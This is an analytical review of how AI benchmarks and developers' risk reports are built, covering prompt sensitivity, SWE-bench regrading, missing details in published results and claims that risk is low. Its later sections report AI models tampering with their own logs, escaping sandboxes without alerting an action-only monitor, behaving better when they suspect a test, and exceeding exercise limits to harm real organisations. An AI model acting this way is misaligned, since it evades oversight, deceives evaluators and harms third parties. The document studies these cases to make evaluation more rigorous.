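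The result is convincing for average scores but less so for single answers. Human reviewers checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of them. On the rest, its correctness varied with the wording of the prompt, but these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Gemma-2 is a small model and was probably guessing at many of these questions. Still, a reader told that a score is stable may wrongly assume that the individual answers are too.

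Changing the judge made almost no difference for six of the seven models in this study. Their average scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were within 0.2 points of each other. The seventh model was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, which scored 0.8 points lower with the Gemini judge than with the GPT judge. Messing, by contrast, found that the judge was the largest source of variance on a safety benchmark. The results probably differ because Hua and colleagues' judges had the correct answers, while there is no answer key for whether a reply is harmful.

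Models are therefore probably much less sensitive to clean rewording than they were in 2023. Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures also suggests this. The average scores varied about as much when the same setup was rerun as when the prompt or temperature changed, so the variation may come entirely from rerunning the test. Epoch AI thinks prompts now matter little for reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests.

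Models are still sensitive to how a prompt is written, though. Typos and padding lowered models' scores in *Brittlebench* in 2026. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), seven models had to decide whether an item belongs to a set, for instance whether "North" is one of the four compass points. Each model's overall accuracy was high, yet few prompt templates got a correct answer from every model every time, and in one class of prompts none did. Hua and colleagues' newest model dates from April 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may be more or less sensitive than the ones they tested.

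For agents, the main concern is now the scaffold rather than the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's published scores on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Different teams built the scaffolds, so this wasn't a controlled test, but the gap is far larger than an error bar of about ±5 points. Epoch AI gives smaller differences for newer models, 11% and 15%, which are still outside the usual interval for 500 tasks.

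Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why ordinary error bars miss these effects. They write the result on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's real ability on the question and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording (s), by settings such as temperature (r), and by the surrounding context (g). Random error averages out over many questions, but the shifts may not, because the same few people usually write all the questions in the same style and run them with the same settings.

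### Marking SWE-bench Verified again

Researchers can also keep a model's answers and mark them again. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model writes a code change, or patch, for each report, and the patch is marked correct if it passes the project's own automated tests.

OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and discarded any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the remaining set with the best scaffold, compared with 16% on the original, partly because the remaining tasks were easier. The developers had to rate whether the tests would reject correct patches, but an optional comment was the only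 place to report that a test was too easy to satisfy. Later audits found many such tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (March 2025) retested passing patches from three tools with all of each project's tests, instead of only the test files that the original fix had changed. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points, slightly more than the usual error bar. Three months later, *UTBoost* added new tests and fixed the program that reads the test results. This exposed 169 patches that had wrongly passed and changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard, where the top two entries had been only four tasks apart.

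*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) misreports this correction. It cites *UTBoost* for a 40.9% change in the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, but that figure is for SWE-bench Lite.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the largest correction, in *SWE-ABS*. They looked for code that the existing tests never ran, wrote plausible but wrong patches to find further gaps, and strengthened the tests for half of the tasks. The new tests rejected about one in five of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. That drop is more than four times the usual error bar of ±3.6 points. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches, so 62.2% may be somewhat too low.

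The reshuffle is less impressive than the drop. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs and found that neighbours in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests. Correcting the errors reordered them no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes would. The order at the top was hardly informative before the correction and probably still isn't. Hu attributes much of this to pass/fail grading. On another benchmark, ALE-Bench, the contest scores separate the top ten agents, but grading them only on whether they beat the median human produces a tie.

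All of these audits examined patches that passed, so they could only lower scores. OpenAI examined tasks that o3 often failed, and found tests that could reject correct patches. In 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One of these tasks can be passed only if the patch contains a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details recalled from the release notes of the software it was repairing, including the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required.

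OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark on 23 February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since leaked questions can inflate its rivals' scores. Such a motive wouldn't weaken the findings much, because outsiders had been publishing evidence of faulty tests for almost a year and OpenAI found leakage in its own models too.

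The scores circulated without some caveats for longer than others. OpenAI's announcement in August 2024 already warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training. The evidence on lax tests became public seven months after the release, and OpenAI's audit of the strict tests came only at the end of the period. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), the scores came to appear regularly in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings over that time. So for much of it, the warnings existed but were in different documents from the scores.

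OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. Both reviews covered only tasks that a first filter had flagged, so more tasks could be broken.

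A model can pass a task classed as broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed about 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete patch can pass. Subtracting 30% from the score would therefore not correct it, and nobody outside OpenAI can correct it properly because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks.

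### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, partly defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the institute's website. He accepts that absolute scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but says that rankings do. Image classifiers that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally also did well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset that matched ImageNet in little except size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and their percentages were never meant to apply to other datasets.

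This is a good answer to many of the results above. If stricter marking lowers every coding agent's score by 10 to 17 points, an agent that scored 75% is still very likely better than one that scored 40%.

But Hardt doesn't claim that the stability extends to today's language models. Unlike the image classifiers, which were all trained on the same pictures, language models are trained on different and often secret data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that one family of models may look better than another simply because it was trained more on tasks like those in the test. This can change the ranking without any cheating, since the test questions themselves needn't have leaked.

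Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how similarly benchmarks rank models with and without extra training. They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, which means two benchmarks put roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. They then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing. Average tau rose to 0.76, or about one pair in eight in opposite orders, and tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for two maths benchmarks using a method that needs no training examples.

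Rankings can replicate, but mainly under conditions that published leaderboards don't meet. The extra training requires access to the model's files, which most leading models' developers don't give. Scores after that training show how good a model could become at a task, while most buyers want to know how good it is now. Zhang and colleagues' models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ 200-fold in size are much easier to rank than the five best systems of a given month.

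Hardt's argument therefore supports the claim that this year's models fix bugs better than those of two years ago, or that one model clearly beats another on the same test in the same set-up. It doesn't support the claim that a model "resolves 79% of real software issues", or conclusions drawn from a narrow lead, a comparison of scores from different providers or scaffolds, or the best models' rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in the six months before OpenAI dropped it. Safety decisions also often depend on the level of a score. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether its models had reached a "medium" risk of acting autonomously, and a model's rank on a leaderboard doesn't show whether it has reached such a threshold.

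None of these experiments involved a reader, so they can't show that the missing caveats misled anyone. Ganhotra gives a hypothetical example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck and reorganises a team around it. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model, but those officers may have discounted the scores heavily or trusted their own trials more. To find out whether missing caveats change decisions, researchers would have to give some people the score alone and others the score with its caveats, and compare what they decide.

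## Counts of what published results leave out

Repeat tests show how far a score can move when an evaluator changes one condition. To learn how often published results give readers enough information to anticipate such a change, several groups have gone through large numbers of results and counted what is missing.

### Papers coded by hand

BetterBench (2024), an early count by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, checked 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most of the benchmarks didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

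Bean and colleagues carried out a much larger review. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences and used a keyword search to cut these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about the 445 papers that qualified. About 71 of the 445 (16.0%) included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

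Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement across 30 questions averaged only a moderate 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Reviewers probably agree more easily on whether a paper prints error bars than on whether its definition of "reasoning" is contested, so the 16.0% may be more reliable than the average suggests. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and practice may have changed since 2024.

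The 16.0% in the results section covers papers with "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests", but a later section of the same paper leaves out the uncertainty estimates and says that only 16.0% "conducted any statistical testing". A paper that printed error bars but ran no test fits only the first description.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, did a similar count for research on bias in hiring software. They coded 28 reports of results from 22 studies, all taken from one earlier survey. Of these reports, 21 gave only point estimates. The other seven (25%) gave some measure of variability, but only four gave it for every result. Although 25% is more than 16%, this is weak evidence that hiring researchers are more careful, because with 28 reports the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 43%. It would be wider if it allowed for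 several reports coming from the same study.

The same paper has an example of what such a count can miss. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified white and Black men. Under a common legal rule of thumb, a selection is discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the other's. By that rule, 55.4% of the screenings were discriminatory (95% interval 54.1% to 56.7%). With a cut-off of 66.6%, which has a statistical justification, the figure was 20.7%. Sampling error was about ±1.3 points, while the choice of cut-off changed the result by about 35 points. A paper that reported the interval but not the cut-off would do well in the count and still omit the larger source of uncertainty.

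Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers they reviewed presented evidence of construct validity. This was evidence in the benchmark's favour, such as its use of real-world tasks, and an author can present it without admitting any doubts. The figure therefore does not show that authors report doubts about what their test measures more readily than they report sampling error. One might expect them to report sampling error more readily, because it has a formula.

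Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and reported that 72 of them (34%) specified the risks they leave uncovered. That wording is ambiguous, but the examples they give, such as leaked test questions, are limitations of the benchmarks. They also describe it as typical to report point estimates without confidence intervals.

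A quarter of the hiring studies gave some measure of variability, but Wilson and colleagues found none that formally expressed the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing where the cut-off should be. This standard is much stricter than the one for safety benchmarks, because even a frank paragraph about limitations wouldn't have met it. The most likely reading of the three reviews is that authors admit limits in words fairly often but seldom put numbers on any kind of doubt. The reviews' samples and definitions differ too much to support a more specific conclusion.

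### The Evaluation Cards audit

*Evaluation Cards*, which Reuel co-led and published in June 2026, is a much larger but much shallower study. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Software counted the filled and empty fields in public records, and nobody read all the results. Most of the records come from a database that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. Volunteers and conversion programs fill this database with scores from papers, leaderboards and test logs. It accepts records with many blank fields because a stricter rule would have excluded many existing results.

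The audit found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one field needed to repeat the test. An ordinary test has only two such fields, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents have three more, the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and the last two were always blank. This standard is lenient in one respect, since someone who knew the temperature and the maximum length would still need the prompt to repeat the test.

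In another respect it is harsh, because a blank field shows only that the database lacks the information, which the original document may contain. Batzner and colleagues report that 71% of the results in the full database came through alphaXiv, a website for reading research papers. The audit covers about half as many results, so its mix of sources may differ. A score copied from a paper's results table can easily arrive without the settings given in the paper's appendix. Information can also be missing for results that don't come from papers. HELM publishes question-by-question records, yet a sample HELM record in the audit gives the software version and the hosting company as "unknown".

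These counts also depend on how results are averaged. The hosting company is missing or unknown for 98% of results in the full database, but for 73% when each of the 31 source formats counts equally. A few very large sources account for much of the difference.

In the audit, the median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete, equivalent to three full fields out of the schema's 28. The fields cover matters such as the benchmark's goals, scoring and known limitations. A field with several parts earns partial credit, and a benchmark's completeness is the average over all 28 fields.

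The median completeness of 10.7% is probably the least informative of the audit's results. Most of the fields come from "benchmark cards", summaries that a language model writes from a benchmark's paper and web pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so the median benchmark very likely had none. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, completeness was 93% for the 64 with cards and 11% for the rest. No benchmark could score above 93%, because two of the 28 fields were blank for all of them. The 10.7% mostly reflects how many cards the project had generated and matched by June 2026, and is weak evidence of how well benchmark authors document their work.

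The audit also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. That party is often an outsider, so the figure does not mean that nobody has checked the developers' claims. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 95.5% of the 401 models had only third-party results and 1.5% had only the developer's. The 98.2% also includes many obscure models and benchmarks that few people would think to retest. Popular benchmarks get more attention, and 41.4% of the models on MMLU-Pro had results from at least two organisations.

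Some retests are missing because nobody added them to the database, and others because the model or benchmark names didn't match. The full database lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as separate models, each with about 600 results. The audit's software can handle spelling differences like this. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, it was right for 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it treats one benchmark as two, two independent results on that benchmark can each look unconfirmed.

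The audit counted results from different parties as divergent if their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a percentage scale. About 900 pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party, and 7.2% of those pairs diverged. But organisations often report different metrics, or use different names for them. For example, the audit keeps HELM's "COT correct" score on MMLU-Pro separate from other evaluators' "accuracy". Only 181 groups had scores from several organisations on the same metric, and 94 of these (51.9%) diverged.

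The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, but it covers fewer than 200 of about 50,000 cases. The paper's introduction gives the 51.9% without the 7.2%, so a reader who stops there might conclude that half of all AI test results fail to replicate.

Some of the disagreements may not be real. The 5% threshold is the same whatever the size of the test, and on a test of 30 questions, two extra right answers are enough to cross it. Mismatched model names can also create apparent disagreements. In the audit's example from MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while another evaluator, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

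### Developers and outsiders

The audit includes 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' records had none of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' records had 16.6% of them on average. Holding the model and benchmark constant makes this comparison fairer than most, but a rate of exactly zero looks more like a fault in how the database collects developers' results than an accurate measure of what developers publish. DeepSeek, for instance, gave both the temperature and the length limit in its report on its R1 model.

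In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A topic got 0 if the document didn't mention it and 3 if the document explained the test in enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64.

How the researchers selected sources probably explains much of that gap. A developer's report scored 0 on each topic it skipped, but the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study that ignored the topic would rarely have been included. They also kept only peer-reviewed outside studies. The result is good evidence that outsiders who study bias describe their tests better than developers who cover it in passing, but it doesn't show that outsiders report more fully in general.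 The scores also measure only how much a source reported, so a detailed account of a bad test could still get a 3.

Changes within one company are more informative, because the selection is the same each time. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting of environmental costs fell sharply across developers after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers, and some gave reasons for the gaps. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Others blamed a lack of good tests or staff. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they confirm that some gaps are deliberate, which a count of missing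 results can't do.

Outsiders can't fill every gap. They can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows how much its data workers were paid. Developers are also more often the only source of results where testing is difficult. They were the only source for 15.1% of the audit's results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

These counts are not fully independent. Reuel led or co-led three of them, Bean co-authored *Every Eval Ever*, and Batzner co-authored Bean's review. Other groups did the reviews of hiring studies and safety benchmarks, and they also found few error bars.

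### When a missing detail does harm

A count can show that readers of most published results can't check certain things for themselves, but not that the results are wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that Bean and colleagues' 16.0% doesn't imply that all the reported differences are noise.

Counts also tend to give every missing detail the same weight. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8%, which differed because of the harness. But the audit requires the harness to be reported only for tests of agents, so either score would have passed its check if it came with the temperature and length limit. A score without the temperature would have failed, although Epoch AI's repeat tests of gpt-oss found no clear effect of temperature on the average score.

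Published results sometimes leave out how a score was calculated. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B when they averaged the model's errors over tokens, and 8.79 when they averaged the same errors over words. Someone comparing perplexity figures from two papers without knowing which average each used could wrongly conclude that one model was much worse.

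Publishing a count may also change what it measures. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when it shows only that they filled in the fields. In a more useful audit, auditors would pick a few hundred blank fields at random and look for the information in the original documents. If it was missing there too, they could rerun the test under the plausible settings and see how many of the published comparisons changed.

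## Close readings of AI developers' capability and risk reports

Someone has to read a developer's test results and conclusion side by side to tell whether the conclusion follows. Counting the details a report leaves out can't show this. Safety reports need this kind of reading most, because companies use them to draw a judgement such as "the risk is low" from test scores, and most people only see the judgement.

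### From a score to a safety claim

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published test results as evidence that their models weren't too dangerous. Most of the reports didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with making known biological weapons, and it counted such help as high risk. It reported its o3 model's results on four biology tests. The model did so well on the first that the test was becoming too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. Those scores look more like evidence of danger than of safety. There may have been a good reason to think o3 was still below the high-risk threshold, but OpenAI didn't give one or say what score would have changed its conclusion.

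Google DeepMind's biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed "thresholds" for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. The lack of explanation mattered less for Google DeepMind's hacking tests, because the scores were low enough to suggest safety by themselves.

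An argument from test scores to safety needs three numbers:

S + E < T

The companies published the scores they measured. They rarely gave the score at which a model becomes dangerous, and they published very little that would help anyone estimate how much higher a skilled and patient user could push the measured score.

E can be large when elicitation is weak. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. The difference of 0.30 was ten times the improvement that Anthropic reported for its next model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, allowing one attempt, and later reported about 0.72, allowing several. Extra attempts alone could produce a jump of that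 size, since a model with a 15% chance of passing on each independent attempt would pass at least once in eight attempts 73% of the time.

In the most extreme case, other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests and raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous at hacking, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that. These are some of the worst known examples, and outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

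The companies have since become more willing to publish bad news. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story on AI monitoring, reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models. OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and attempts by its agents to tamper with their own logs. This is progress, since the usual complaint in 2025 was that companies reported good news without an argument for it, but it doesn't supply T. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still found companies' safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

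### What "low" stands for

Anthropic has set out its reasoning in much more detail than it did in 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and divides the argument into numbered claims. One part covers misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would object to, other than by honest mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through this part claim by claim. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It then breaks each risk down:

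risk = probability × harm if it happens × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic mostly describes the terms with words of degree. Severe unknown misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these to mean a 1% probability with 20% of the harm remaining after mitigation, which multiplies to 0.2%. Another might take them to mean 10% and 45%, which gives 4.5%. Both readings fit the wording, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than 20.

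The "very unlikely" combines four weaker judgements. Anthropic bases it on its experience of earlier models ("unlikely"), experiments in which it trained models badly on purpose ("somewhat unlikely"), the training methods it used ("somewhat unlikely") and its tests of the models' behaviour ("unlikely"). Suppose that each line of evidence, taken alone, would lower the probability from 50% to 20% for "unlikely" or 33% for "somewhat unlikely". If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 1.5%. If they all rest on the same observations, they lower it only to about 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since experience with earlier models presumably includes the results of testing them. Mowshowitz found the evidence from the experiments and the training methods especially hard to judge from outside.

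Anthropic concluded from its claims that the risk was "very low", but rated it "low" because of "increased uncertainty". The higher rating therefore reflected more doubt, not a higher central estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) left out this distinction and attributed the change from "very low" to "low" to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked real organisations during tests. The incidents may well have caused the doubt. But the article also described the category as covering "smaller hazards", although Anthropic's claims there are about catastrophic harm. Its readers would have thought that Anthropic had found a greater risk of less serious harm.

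METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also guessed that "low" was right, but for a different reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

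The reason for a low risk rating matters because limited capability is temporary. Good safeguards that keep the risk low may also work on next year's model, but a rating that depends on the model's weakness has to be argued again for each stronger model. Even a fair one-line summary tends to omit the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which includes METR's doubt and its agreement but not why it agreed.

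It is also getting harder to show that a model is weak. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought, partly because of other information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

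By December, AISI had tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, directly. It told the model to try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. According to 凤凰网, 45% of the model's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. This evidence weakens the argument that the models aren't capable enough to be dangerous, though it doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5.2 "low"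 too.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of AI automating research and development and speeding it up dangerously as "very low", based partly on a staff survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its wording and answer options were poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the "very low" rating because of its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had needed to rely on Anthropic's evidence.

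In August Anthropic rated the automation risk "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because the models had reached the top of its best tests. Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, which was its threshold for concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it seriously disagreed with Anthropic in considering it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

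The word's meaning can also change from one report to the next. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons between February and August. According to Mowshowitz, the revised weapons threshold depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The public version of the risk report, however, left out examples that Jurkovic and colleagues saw in Anthropic's internal version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider relying on the public evidence, however carefully they read it, would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

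In November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So METR knew far more than it had in October, but its readers had to take more of its findings on trust. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it a greater loss that nobody else can examine it.

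Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no powers that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties are a good reason to discount METR's agreement that the risk is low, but a poor reason to discount its criticisms, which an overly friendly reviewer would be more likely to leave out.

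Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the investigators too. When her own team investigated an incident at OpenAI, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. In July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The July figure had counted only the incidents found by then. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's routine monitoring hadn't caught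 the first three, which the company found only when it went back to look, so METR's reluctance to give the safeguards much credit seems reasonable.

### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model knows it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives an extreme case. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

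The 96% needs a caveat too, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If that is also 96% of the time, suspicion can't make its test behaviour unusual. If it is 5%, the test may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Experiments suggest that models' suspicion that they are being tested affects their behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Evaluation awareness is therefore an important caveat for almost any claim that a model behaves well.

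Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but argues that this awareness only partly undermines the tests. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them far more if the model really were dangerous. Invented numbers show why. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model would pass the tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If a dangerous model can spot tests and would pass 90% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

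Searching a model's written reasoning for suspicion isn't enough to measure how often it recognises tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who looked only at how often the models mentioned being tested would have concluded that the problem was declining. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, and that without it they may soon be unable to verify serious safety claims.

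The caveat that a model may think a test is simulated applies mostly to good behaviour. In AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

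Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI replayed the situation, and also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but might not if it came from awareness of the test.

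Some press accounts have kept this caveat. XenoSpectrum put the disagreement in its summary. 凤凰网 included the 96% and made clear that it came from a test before release, but only in the body of the article. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), reported Anthropic's warning that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The headline omits the warning. Three articles are too few to show what the press usually does.

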